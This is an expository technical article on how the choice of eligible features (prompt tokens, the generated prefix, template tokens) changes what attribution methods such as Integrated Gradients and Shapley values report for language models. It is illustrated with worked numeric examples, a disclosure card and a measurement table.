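# How the choice of eligible features shapes what an attribution score explains in language models

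## Attribution scores and the features that can receive them

Feature attribution methods explain an output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, the attribution score, for how much it contributed to that output. A doctor can use these scores to see which region of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, and an editor can use them to look for the sentence in a source document that led a language model to make a wrong claim in its summary. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions.

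Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, which take a fixed input and return one answer. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The analyst therefore has to decide which parts of this growing text can receive a score. A feature here is any part of the input, the model or the generation process that a method can score, and the eligible set contains the features that may receive a score in a given analysis.

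### Tokens, and why each one is first an output and then an input

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Mindful Modeler's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is split into eight tokens, including two each for "Krusty" and "Krab". From this sequence, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In the example, the most probable token is "No", with a probability of about 36%, or a log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of about −1.02.

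A decoding rule now picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw, and appends it to the input. The model runs again on the longer sequence. If x stands for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the generated tokens, the probability of the whole response follows from the chain rule of probability:

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. An analyst can also use this sum to score a response that already exists. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) feed the model the original response token by token and record the probability it assigns to each token, instead of letting it write a new response.

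In the Krusty Krab example, "No" is an output at the first step and an input at every later step. The tokens the model has produced so far form the generated prefix. Whether the prefix is eligible affects the number of scores. For eight input tokens and six output tokens, Mindful Modeler counts 8 × 6 = 48 scores, because the procedure in the post appends "No" to the input but never varies it. If generated tokens could also receive scores, the count would be 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 = 63.

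### What a chat model reads

A person who types a question into a chat assistant sees only part of what the model receives. The software around the model places the question in a template, and the model reads the result as one continuous sequence. The details vary from model to model, but a typical sequence runs in this order:

- a start token, which marks the beginning of the text;
- the system prompt, in which the developer gives standing instructions, between template markers that open and close it;
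- the user's question, again between markers;
- a marker that opens the model's turn;
- the generated prefix, which is empty at the first step and grows by one token at each step after that.

The start token and the template markers are special tokens, which mark structure and carry no content. In a longer conversation, the sequence also includes the earlier questions and answers, each with its markers. In *The Attribution Contract*, Nguyen (2026) sorts a chat model's input into much the same groups.

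The model converts every token, special or ordinary, into an embedding, which is a long vector of numbers. An attribution method that works on embeddings can therefore score the start token the same way it scores the word "dog". Unless someone restricts which tokens are eligible, every position in the sequence receives a score.

### How the methods compute a score

Every attribution method explains a single number, called the attributed quantity and written f(x) for an input x with features x₁ to xₘ. For a language model, f(x) is usually the logit or log-probability of the target, which is the token or longer span of text being explained.

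Most methods also need a baseline, the neutral value that stands for a feature's absence. For text, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, propose an all-zero embedding, the counterpart of a black image in computer vision. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions an empty string as the baseline for a sentiment classifier. An analyst can also delete a token or replace it with another. Shilpika and colleagues instead average the response's probability over all the tokens in the vocabulary that could fill that position, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the response's original probability divided by this average.

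Ablation is the most direct approach. It removes or replaces a feature, runs the model again and records the difference:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. Ablating features one at a time takes one run of the model per feature, and it can miss relevant features. If two sentences of a document both contain the answer, removing either one may not change the output, in which case both score zero.

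Gradient times input replaces the many runs with one calculation. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the distance of the feature from its baseline:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

With a zero baseline, the bracket reduces to xᵢ, which gives the method its name. For a token, xᵢ is an embedding, so the method multiplies the embedding and its gradient coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all features. The result is only a first-order estimate, which treats f as a straight line, and it fails where f is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and the feature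 gets no credit for the increase, even though it alone produced it.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). In the small example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over roughly 20 to 300 points. For text, most of these points are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any actual token.

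Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Features enter one by one, starting from the baseline, and a feature's score is the average change in f when it enters, taken over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought this idea and six existing methods into one framework called SHAP. Exact calculation requires a value of f for every subset of the features, which is 256 values for eight tokens and over a million for twenty, so practical tools use sampling.

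Another family of methods takes scores from inside the network. Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads compute weights for how much the current position takes from each earlier one. Some methods use these weights as scores. *Noiser* (2025) includes one that averages the last layer's weights across its heads, and another, attention rollout, that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to follow information through the model. An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a token, not how much the token affects the output, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that earlier research found simple averages unreliable.

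Relevance propagation starts from the output f(x) and passes this amount back layer by layer. Each unit distributes what it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole amount reaches the input. Researchers disagree about whether the scores depend on how a network implements its function. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample in which two networks with identical outputs receive different relevance scores, which rules out a general guarantee of invariance. Sarpong and Commey rate the method as invariant to implementation, but only under standard rules and for particular architectures.

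Surrogate models, finally, learn the scores from ablations. The analyst switches random subsets of the features off, records f each time, and fits a simple formula to the results:

f(v) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

Each vᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the fitted weight wᵢ is that feature's score. LIME, a widely used method of this type, gives more weight to ablations that stay close to the original input. If the subsets are weighted in one particular way and the formula includes a constant term, the fitted weights are exactly the Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the scored units "sources" and let the analyst choose whether they are tokens, sentences or paragraphs, and whether they come from all of the input or only part of it.

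The features can also be parts of the model itself rather than pieces of text. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to attention heads and neurons, using essentially the same formulas as for text.

### Completeness

Some methods guarantee a fixed total. Completeness is the property that the scores sum to the change in the attributed quantity between baseline and real input:

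score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₘ = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated Gradients is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus. As α goes from 0 to 1, f changes at a rate equal to the sum of the products (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The integral of that rate is both the total change in f and the sum of the scores. Shapley values are also complete, because the changes along any one order of entry add up to the total. Relevance propagation preserves a total too, but in its basic form that total is f(x), which matches the definition only if f is zero at the baseline.

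Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁ × x₂ to show how attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The function rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). They calculate the Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for this example, and the other rows of the table come from applying the remaining formulas to it.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
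|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one feature at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Linear surrogate, least-squares fit to all four on/off combinations, no constant term | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |

When the output is the product of two features, ablation credits each feature with the entire output, because the product is zero if either one is missing. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone, but treating the scores as shares of the output counts the same effect twice.

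The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while the model, input and method stay the same, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₁ now has the same value in the baseline and the input. An analyst can exclude a feature from the scoring this way while the model still receives it as input, but doing so can change the other features' scores.

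### The five parts of an attribution question

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores for language models should state five things, which make up an "attribution contract". Their initials in the paper's notation spell SCOPE.

S is the attributed quantity, such as a logit, a probability or a log-probability. C is what the analysis holds fixed. A fixed feature keeps its real value in the input while others vary, and it gets no score. O is the target, the output to explain. P is the generation process. Most language models generate text from left to right, one token at a time, but diffusion language models refine a draft over several rounds, so an intermediate draft or a round of refinement can also be a feature. E is the set of eligible features.

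Nguyen illustrates the scheme with a model that is prompted to translate "The dog is black." into French and generates "Le chien est noir." An analyst who wants to explain this output with Integrated Gradients can use any of three settings. The model, text, method and left-to-right generation process are the same in all three.

| Setting | Target | Attributed quantity | Held fixed | Eligible features |
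|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt only |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | log-probability of the whole sentence | the generated sentence | prompt only |

In the local next-token setting, the largest scores fall on "Le chien est". This is reasonable, since these three words greatly narrow down what can come next by establishing that the sentence is in French, is about a dog, and is ready for a description. The map shows which parts of the available context helped to predict "noir". Taking it as evidence that the English sentence hardly mattered is a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

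The prompt-conditioned setting keeps "Le chien est" in the input but does not score it. The highest score now goes to "black", which "noir" translates. This map is probably the one to use for checking whether the model translated the source correctly, while the local map is more useful for studying how the model keeps its French grammatical.

In the span-level setting, the target is the whole French sentence. Its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and Integrated Gradients preserves sums. If the generated text and the baseline stay fixed, an English word's score for the sentence is therefore the sum of its scores for each French token. "Dog" can receive credit for contributing to "chien", even if it contributes little to "noir".

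Two analysts can agree on all five parts and still get different scores if one replaces missing tokens with zeros and the other deletes them. Nguyen treats such choices, including the path that Integrated Gradients follows, as part of the computation, separate from the question the scores are used to answer. That separation is hard to maintain for the baseline. In the two-feature example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changed the question from what both features contribute together to what x₂ adds when x₁ is already present. A full description of an attribution score therefore needs to include the baseline as well as the five parts.

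Fewer of these choices arise with a classifier, because it doesn't take its own output as input and so has no generated prefix to include or leave out. Nguyen's scheme gives it one standard setting: the target is the predicted class, the attributed quantity is its log-probability, the process is a single step from input to output, nothing is held fixed, and all input features are eligible. This setting is somewhat oversimplified, because classifiers still leave open several choices that Sarpong and Commey propose authors should report, including which number they attribute (a logit, a probability or a loss), what counts as a feature, and which baseline they use. For example, an analyst explaining why a model rated a film review as negative still has to choose between words and tokens as features, and between an empty review and a string of neutral words or tokens as the baseline.

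## What happens to the features that are left out

An analyst who wants scores only for the prompt has to do something with the generated prefix. In Nguyen's prompt-conditioned setting, "Le chien est" stays in the input but gets no score. The analyst could also score every token and then drop the prefix's scores, or take the prefix out of the input before starting. People may describe any of these as excluding the prefix, but they can produce different scores for the prompt words. The three operations are:

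- hiding, in which the method scores all features and the analyst then leaves some scores out of the results;
- holding fixed, in which a feature keeps its real value in every run of the model while the method varies the others;
- deleting, in which a feature is absent from every run of the model.

A small formula is enough to compare them:

f = p + 2.5q + 3g + 2pg

Here f is the target's logit, p and q are two words of the prompt, and g is the generated prefix. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The term 2pg is an interaction, meaning one feature's effect depends on another. The word p adds 1 to the logit if the prefix is absent and 3 if it is present. "Black" might behave this way in the translation example. A French sentence rarely starts with "noir", so "black" may do little to make "noir" likely until the model has written "Le chien est".

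With three features there are eight possible inputs, and f has these values:

| Prompt words present | f without g | f with g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 |
| p | 1 | 6 |
| q | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| p and q | 3.5 | 8.5 |

### Three answers for the same prompt word

If all three features are eligible, Shapley values use the whole table. Feature p adds 1 in the half of the possible orders where it enters before g and 3 in the half where it enters after g, so its score is the average, 2. The prefix g likewise adds 3 or 5 and scores 4, while q always adds 2.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. For example, on the straight line from baseline to input, the gradient for p is 1 + 2α, which averages 2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The three scores sum to 8.5, the full change in f.

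Hiding the prefix, g, leaves scores of 2 for p and 2.5 for q. Their sum is 4.5, which is the full change of 8.5 minus the prefix's score of 4. Together, the two prompt words add 3.5 without the prefix and 5.5 with it, so 4.5 is the average of the two effects and doesn't measure either one. The hidden score still affects the result because it already includes half of the interaction.

Holding g fixed restricts the calculation to the right-hand column. There p always adds 3 and q always adds 2.5, so p now ranks above q. Their scores sum to 5.5, the difference between the full input (8.5) and an input with only the prefix (3). The 3 that the prefix contributes alone is part of the starting value, so it isn't included in either score. Nguyen makes the same point in a footnote, saying that with the prefix held fixed, the scores sum to what the prompt contributes given the prefix, not to the model's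 total behaviour at that step. To do this with Integrated Gradients, Nguyen sets the baseline at every generated position to the token's real embedding, which gives those positions a score of zero.

Deleting g restricts the calculation to the left-hand column, where p gets 1 and q gets 2.5. These scores sum to 3.5, the difference in logit between an input with both prompt words and an empty one. But the model's actual prediction had a logit of 8.5, so the analysis now explains a different prediction. In the translation example, it would explain how likely "noir" is as the first word of the answer.

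| Treatment of g | Score of p | Score of q | Sum of the reported scores | What the sum equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible and shown (score 4) | 2 | 2.5 | 8.5 | f(p, q, g) − f(nothing) |
| Hidden | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | f(p, q, g) − f(nothing) − score of g |
| Held fixed | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | f(p, q, g) − f(g) |
| Deleted | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | f(p, q) − f(nothing) |

Many displays rescale the scores so that they add up to 100%. The word p then has a share of 44% when g is hidden, 55% when g is held fixed and 29% when g is deleted. The reader can no longer tell from the sum which operation the analyst chose.

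Analysts may also restrict the eligible features to save computation, which changes what the scores mean. With ten prompt words and ten generated tokens all eligible, exact Shapley values require over a million evaluations of f. Holding the generated tokens fixed or deleting them reduces this to 1,024.

### How the methods divide an interaction

The example follows a general rule. Any function of features that are either present or absent is a sum of terms: a constant, one term for each feature, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. Subtraction gives the size of each term. For the pair p and g, it is

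f(p, g) − f(p) − f(g) + f(nothing) = 6 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 2

This is the part of the output that appears only when both features are present. Let a(T) be the size of the term for a group of features T, and n(T) the number of features in the group. When features enter one by one, the term adds nothing until the last member of the group enters. Across all possible orders, each member is equally often the last, so Shapley values divide the term equally:

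scoreᵢ = Σ a(T) / n(T), summed over all groups T that contain feature i

If some features are held fixed, they are present from the start. Only the eligible members of a group still have to enter, and one of them always completes it. With e(T) for the number of eligible members, the score becomes

scoreᵢ = Σ a(T) / e(T), summed over the same groups

Each term's credit is divided equally among only its eligible members. A term with no eligible members is part of the starting value, so no feature receives credit for it. If the analyst deletes a feature instead of just making it ineligible, every term that contains it disappears, because the group can never be complete. The remaining terms are still divided equally.

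The word p receives 1 from the interaction 2pg if the prefix g is eligible, 2 if g is held fixed and 0 if g is deleted. Adding the 1 that p contributes alone gives it scores of 2, 3 and 1. Likewise, a three-feature term 6pqg would add 2 to each feature's score if all three were eligible. It would add 3 each to the scores of p and q if g were held fixed, and nothing if g were deleted.

A feature that doesn't interact with any excluded feature gets the same score under all three operations, as q does. The choice matters only where the model combines eligible and excluded features, which it does constantly when generating text, since each new token has to fit both the prompt and the words before it. Nguyen found in a real model that the ranking of prompt tokens changes when the prefix is held fixed.

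Interactions can also be negative. Suppose the word "French" in the prompt (r) and the French words in the prefix (g) each suffice to show the model which language to use:

f = r + g − rg

When the word "French" and the prefix are both eligible, each gets a score of ½. Holding the prefix fixed reduces the score of "French" to 0, because the word adds nothing once the prefix is there. Deleting the prefix raises the score of "French" to 1. The 0 correctly measures what the word adds to this prediction given the prefix, but it doesn't show that the word was irrelevant to the answer. Without the word, the model might never have started writing in French.

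For these formulas, Integrated Gradients also gives each feature in a product of n features 1/n of the term, because the average of αⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/n. This depends on each feature appearing only to the first power. The terms pg and p²g have the same values whenever both features are 0 or 1, so Shapley values treat them identically. Integrated Gradients also uses the points in between, so it gives p two thirds of the term p²g and g one third. A language model is far more complicated than either formula, so the two methods will usually divide interactions differently. They agree when g is held fixed, because p is then the only eligible feature in the term and completeness requires both methods to give it the entire amount.

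### Which methods react to the eligible set

Leave-one-out, which ablates one feature at a time, gives the other features the same scores whether the prefix is eligible or fixed, because it measures each feature's effect while all the others keep their real values. For p, the score is 8.5 − 5.5 = 3 in both cases. The gradient at the real input is also the same in both cases. For p it is 1 + 2g, which equals 3 because g is 1.

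Leaving g out of the eligible features doesn't change the leave-one-out scores of p and q, only their normalised shares. The scores are 3 for p, 2.5 for q and 5 for g. They add up to 10.5 instead of 8.5 because p and g each receive the whole interaction. The share of p is 29% when g is eligible and 55% when it is not, but p ranks above q either way. Attention weights from a single run of the model on the real input behave the same way, because the choice of eligible features doesn't affect that run.

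Deleting the prefix changes the input at which leave-one-out and the gradient are measured, so both then give p a score of 1.

Methods that vary several features together are affected by both operations. The surrogate in the last row of this table is a linear formula with a constant term, fitted to all combinations, weighted equally.

| Method | All eligible: p, q, g | g held fixed: p, q | g deleted: p, q |
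|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3, 2.5, 5 | 3, 2.5 | 1, 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 3, 2.5, 5 | 3, 2.5 | 1, 2.5 |
| Shapley values | 2, 2.5, 4 | 3, 2.5 | 1, 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, 2.5, 4 | 3, 2.5 | 1, 2.5 |
| Linear surrogate | 2, 2.5, 4 | 3, 2.5 | 1, 2.5 |

How much a surrogate's scores change when features are left out depends on the ablations used to fit it. If each feature independently stays present with probability k, the fitted weight of p is 1 + 2k. This is 2 at k = 0.5, as in the table, and 2.8 at k = 0.9, which is close to the leave-one-out score. LIME gives extra weight to ablations close to the original input, which also moves the score of p from 2 towards 3. When the prefix is rarely removed, p gets almost the same score as it would if the prefix were fixed.

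With another intermediate method, an analyst can easily hold features fixed without meaning to. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) propose a sliding window in *llmSHAP* to reduce the computation that Shapley values require for language models. The method calculates Shapley values for only the few features inside the window and keeps all the others present. It then moves the window along by one feature and averages each feature's scores over all the windows that contained it. A window of one feature is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as long as the input gives ordinary Shapley values.

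In the order p, q, g, a window of two features covers first p and q, then q and g. The word p and the prefix g are never in the same window, so each receives the whole interaction, and the scores are 3 for p, 2.5 for q and 5 for g. If the order were p, g, q, the first window would contain both p and g and divide the interaction between them. The scores would then be 2 for p, 2.5 for q and 4.5 for g. All three features are eligible in both cases and the formula is the same, but the scores depend on how far apart the features are. This may be a serious drawback for language models, where a word at the start of a long prompt can interact with a token generated much later.

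Naudot and colleagues point out that the sliding window, like leave-one-out, doesn't guarantee completeness. Even ordinary Shapley values can lose it if the model generates a new random answer for each evaluation of f. The same subset of features can then have two different values, which don't cancel when the scores are added. Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it restores the guarantee. The sums in the p, q, g example therefore hold only if each subset has one fixed value of f.

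### The choice that comes before removal

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compare 26 explanation methods by treating each as a combination of three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the effects of removal (for example, with Shapley values or leave-one-out). Because these choices are independent, Covert et al. also test more than 60 new combinations.

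Most models need a value for every input, so a feature can't be removed just by withholding it. Covert and colleagues therefore define a subset function F(S), which gives an output for any subset S of the features and doesn't depend on the values of the others. The table of eight values is a subset function for p, q and g. For a real model, a subset function can be constructed by setting the left-out features to zero or to default values, or by averaging over their other possible values. A language model can also read a shorter text, but deleting words shifts the positions of later ones and may leave an ungrammatical sentence.

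The framework starts from a given set of features and doesn't include a separate choice of which ones are eligible. An analyst can hold a left-out feature g fixed by evaluating F only on subsets that contain g, or delete it by evaluating F only on subsets that don't. Two analysts could therefore agree on all three of the paper's choices and still report scores of 3 and 1 for p, so the eligible set has to be a fourth choice, made before the other three.

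### When features carry information about each other

So far, an absent feature has always had the value 0. Many methods for Shapley values instead average the model's output over values from a dataset, and they do this in two ways. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare them. With interventional values, the method fills in absent features without regard to the ones that are present. With observational values, it fills them in with values that are likely given the ones that are present:

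interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

E stands for the average, and do(…) means setting the features in S to their real values without changing the assumptions about the rest. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches are equivalent only if the features are statistically independent.

With observational values, the eligible set matters even if the model contains no interactions. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people from a US health survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. Its inputs were age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero. When the researchers added it to the eligible features in an observational analysis of the same model, it received credit and the scores of the other features fell.

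An example adapted from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows how a feature with no effect on the output can still receive a nonzero score. The model's output is x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second feature, x₂, has no effect on the output but equals x₁ in 90% of cases. For an input where both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores must sum to 0.5. Interventional Shapley values assign all of it to x₁. With observational values, conditioning on x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. The contribution of x₂ is therefore 0.4 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, which averages to a score of 0.2, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.3.

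Excluding x₂ from the observational analysis now has three possible results. Hiding its score leaves x₁ with 0.3. Holding x₂ fixed at 1 makes the starting expected output 0.9, so x₁ gets only 0.1. Treating x₂ as unknown throughout, which is the closest equivalent of deleting it, gives x₁ the full 0.5. The rule about interactions still applies, but to v(S) rather than to the model's formula, and the averaging has introduced an interaction into v(S) that the formula doesn't contain.

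Words in a text predict each other strongly, so this matters for any language-model method that fills gaps with likely words. The method by Shilpika and colleagues fills gaps this way but varies only one position at a time, so making the other positions ineligible does not change its scores, as with leave-one-out.

Researchers disagree about which kind of value to use. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over likely values is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Chen and colleagues, two of whom also worked with Covert, recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and observational values for studying the world through its data. They support this with two experiments. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants lowered their predicted risk of default faster by changing the features that interventional values ranked highest. In the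 second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and observational values identified more of those genes than interventional values did.

The loan result is less informative than it looks, because the ranking was bound to do well. Applicants in the experiment "change" a feature by setting it to the average, and for a linear model the interventional score is exactly the resulting change in the output. The experiment still illustrates why someone who wants to change a model's decision needs scores for features that the model uses.

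*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same recommendation as Chen and colleagues, but warns that filling in values independently can give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. Holding a generated prefix fixed carries a similar risk. Computing the starting value may require running the model on "Le chien est" without the English sentence it translates, so the score of "black" partly depends on how the model handles a strange input.

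### A disclosure card for Shapley explanations

Pliatsika argues in *We need to explain our explanations* that a Shapley explanation is incomplete without a record of the choices behind it. The paper proposes a general definition in which the features that share the credit can differ from the model's inputs, so an analyst can group several inputs into one feature or exclude some of them. For example, a person who wants to know how to get a better decision has little use for a score for age, which they can't change. Pliatsika therefore holds age constant in the calculation and scores only the features that a person can act on.

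The proposed record is a short form called the Shapley Card. The right-hand column shows how an analyst could fill it in for the p, q, g example with the prefix held fixed.

| Field | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended context | why someone made the explanation | to see what the prompt words add, given the generated text |
| Explicand | the input to explain | p = 1, q = 1, g = 1 |
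| Model | the model and its inputs | f, with three features that are present or absent |
| Target | the outcome to explain, with its unit | the target's logit |
| Reference | the data for comparison | p = 0, q = 0, g = 1 |
| Attributes | the features that share the credit | p and q |
| Assumptions | how the method fills in absent features | with the reference value |
| Other | the implementation and any approximation error | exact calculation |

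If the analyst had deleted the prefix, the entry under "Attributes" would be the same, but g would be 0 in both the explicand and the reference. If the analyst had hidden the prefix's score, the attributes would include g, the reference would be 0 for all three features, and the analyst would have to note the missing score under "Other". Readers therefore can't identify the operation from a list of the scored features alone.

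The entry under "Reference" also determines how much the sums of two explanations' scores differ. Pliatsika shows that if two explanations of the same input use different reference data, their sums differ by the difference between the model's average outputs on those data. In the example, f is 0 for the reference with no features and 3 for the reference with only the prefix, so the sums, 8.5 and 5.5, also differ by 3.

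One of Pliatsika's case studies shows that changing the comparison group and the target can greatly change the scores, even when the list of scored features stays the same. It uses 28,000 invented applicants for a survival show, with muscle mass, height and gender as features. At medium muscle mass, a man gets a "maybe", while a woman gets one only if she is tall enough. One woman of medium muscle mass was too short and got a "no". A standard explanation compared her with all applicants and ranked muscle mass highest. A second explanation compared her only with applicants who got a "maybe" and used that answer as its target. It gave muscle mass no credit and ranked gender highest. The second explanation matches the rule that excluded her, and someone checking the show for discrimination could draw different conclusions from the two.

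The card overlaps with the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose for attribution methods. Besides the attributed quantity, the features and the baseline, the checklist covers how absent features are treated, whether scores are normalised or cut off before display, and the results of tests on the scores. Neither the card nor the checklist has a separate entry for features held fixed. Nguyen's contract has one, but it treats the baseline as part of the computation. For a language model, it is probably best to combine these proposals and state whether each group of tokens was eligible, hidden, held fixed or deleted.

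One of the two objections Pliatsika responds to is that a single standard version would be easier to understand and would let people compare models, while a form full of parameters burdens the reader. Pliatsika replies that a standard version also fixes a standard question, which may not be the reader's. This is a good argument against relying on one version alone, but a tool could still offer a default for comparisons and print the card next to it.

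Pliatsika argues that even an analyst with a complete causal model would have to choose a reference group and a target. This answers the other objection, that explanations contradict each other only because analysts don't know the causes behind their data, and that a complete causal model would leave one correct answer. The p, q, g example supports Pliatsika's reply, because its formula is fully known and the Shapley value of p is still 1, 2 or 3, depending on what the analyst does with the prefix.

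## Prompt tokens and the model's own generated tokens

The three settings that Nguyen applies to the French translation example give a complete method such as Integrated Gradients different totals to divide. Here x is the prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the generated prefix, yₜ is the target, n is the number of generated tokens, and a prime marks a baseline:

- Local next-token (prompt and prefix eligible): log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x′, y′₁ … y′ₜ₋₁)
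- Prompt-conditioned (prompt eligible, prefix held fixed): log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)
- Span-level (prompt eligible, whole response as target): log p(y₁ … yₙ | x) − log p(y₁ … yₙ | x′)

### The three totals in numbers

Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities to the four French words. In the middle column, a neutral baseline replaces the prompt, but the French words before the target stay in place.

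| Target | Probability with the real prompt | Probability with a neutral prompt | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.80 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| chien | 0.90 | 0.003 | 5.7 |
| est | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| noir | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.4 |

In the prompt-conditioned setting, the prompt words share a total attribution of 3.4 for "noir". If the probability of "noir" falls to 0.0001 when both the prompt and the prefix are neutral, the local next-token total is 9.1. The difference of 5.7 is the contribution of the prefix "Le chien est" when the prompt is neutral.

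The span-level total is the sum of the last column, 15.1. Less than a quarter of it comes from "noir", and the largest part comes from "chien", the least likely word under a neutral prompt. A span-level analysis could therefore rank "dog" above "black", even if "black" scores far higher than "dog" when the target is "noir" alone. An analyst who wants to know about the colour should choose "noir" as the target.

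The span-level setting works better for instructions that take effect early. The word "French" in the prompt may get almost no credit for "noir" once the prefix is in French, but it can get full credit for "Le", where there is no prefix yet, and the span-level sum includes that credit.

Each term in the calculation keeps the French words that the model wrote, so the total measures how much the prompt raised the probability of that exact sentence. It doesn't measure what the model would have written for a different prompt, and it leaves out equally good translations in other words. Nguyen describes the prompt's influence in this setting as propagating through the generated text, which suggests a broader measurement than this one.

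### Two ways to score a whole response

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the span-level setting but also excludes punctuation and formatting markers, which it calls skip tokens, to reduce noise. The eligible set is therefore smaller than the prompt, and readers need to know this when they compare the paper's scores with those of another prompt-only method.

The score that Shilpika and colleagues compute by averaging over possible replacements for a prompt token also explains a whole response. For the token at position i and the response r, the formula is

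Aᵢ = log [ p(r | prompt) / Σᵥ B(v) × p(r | prompt with v at position i) ]

B(v) is the probability of token v at position i given the rest of the prompt, including the tokens after i. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the researchers use Bayes' rule to compute B(v). It is proportional to the probability of v given the earlier prompt tokens, multiplied by the probability of the later prompt tokens given the earlier tokens and v.

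The sum in this formula's denominator includes the real prompt token, so the denominator is at least B(real token) × p(r | prompt) and the score can't exceed −log B(real token). If the rest of the prompt gives "black" a probability of 5%, its score can reach 3.0. A word with a probability of 90% can't score above about 0.1, however much the response depends on it. A low score for a predictable word, such as the second half of a familiar name, may therefore not mean that the response depends little on it. Integrated Gradients has no such limit, so the two methods can rank prompt tokens differently even when they share a target and an eligible set.

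### A measurement on 120 questions

Nguyen measured how much difference the prefix makes in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts language model in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. The prompts were 120 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. The model wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline to the logit of the generated token.

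When all tokens were eligible, the generated prefix received 29% of the total absolute attribution and the question received 25%. The other columns of this table rescale Nguyen's figures to show what a reader would see if the analyst hid one group of scores.

| Group of tokens | All scores shown | Prefix hidden | Template tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prefix | 29% | – | 45% |
| Question | 25% | 35% | 39% |
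| System prompt | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Template tokens | 36% | 51% | – |

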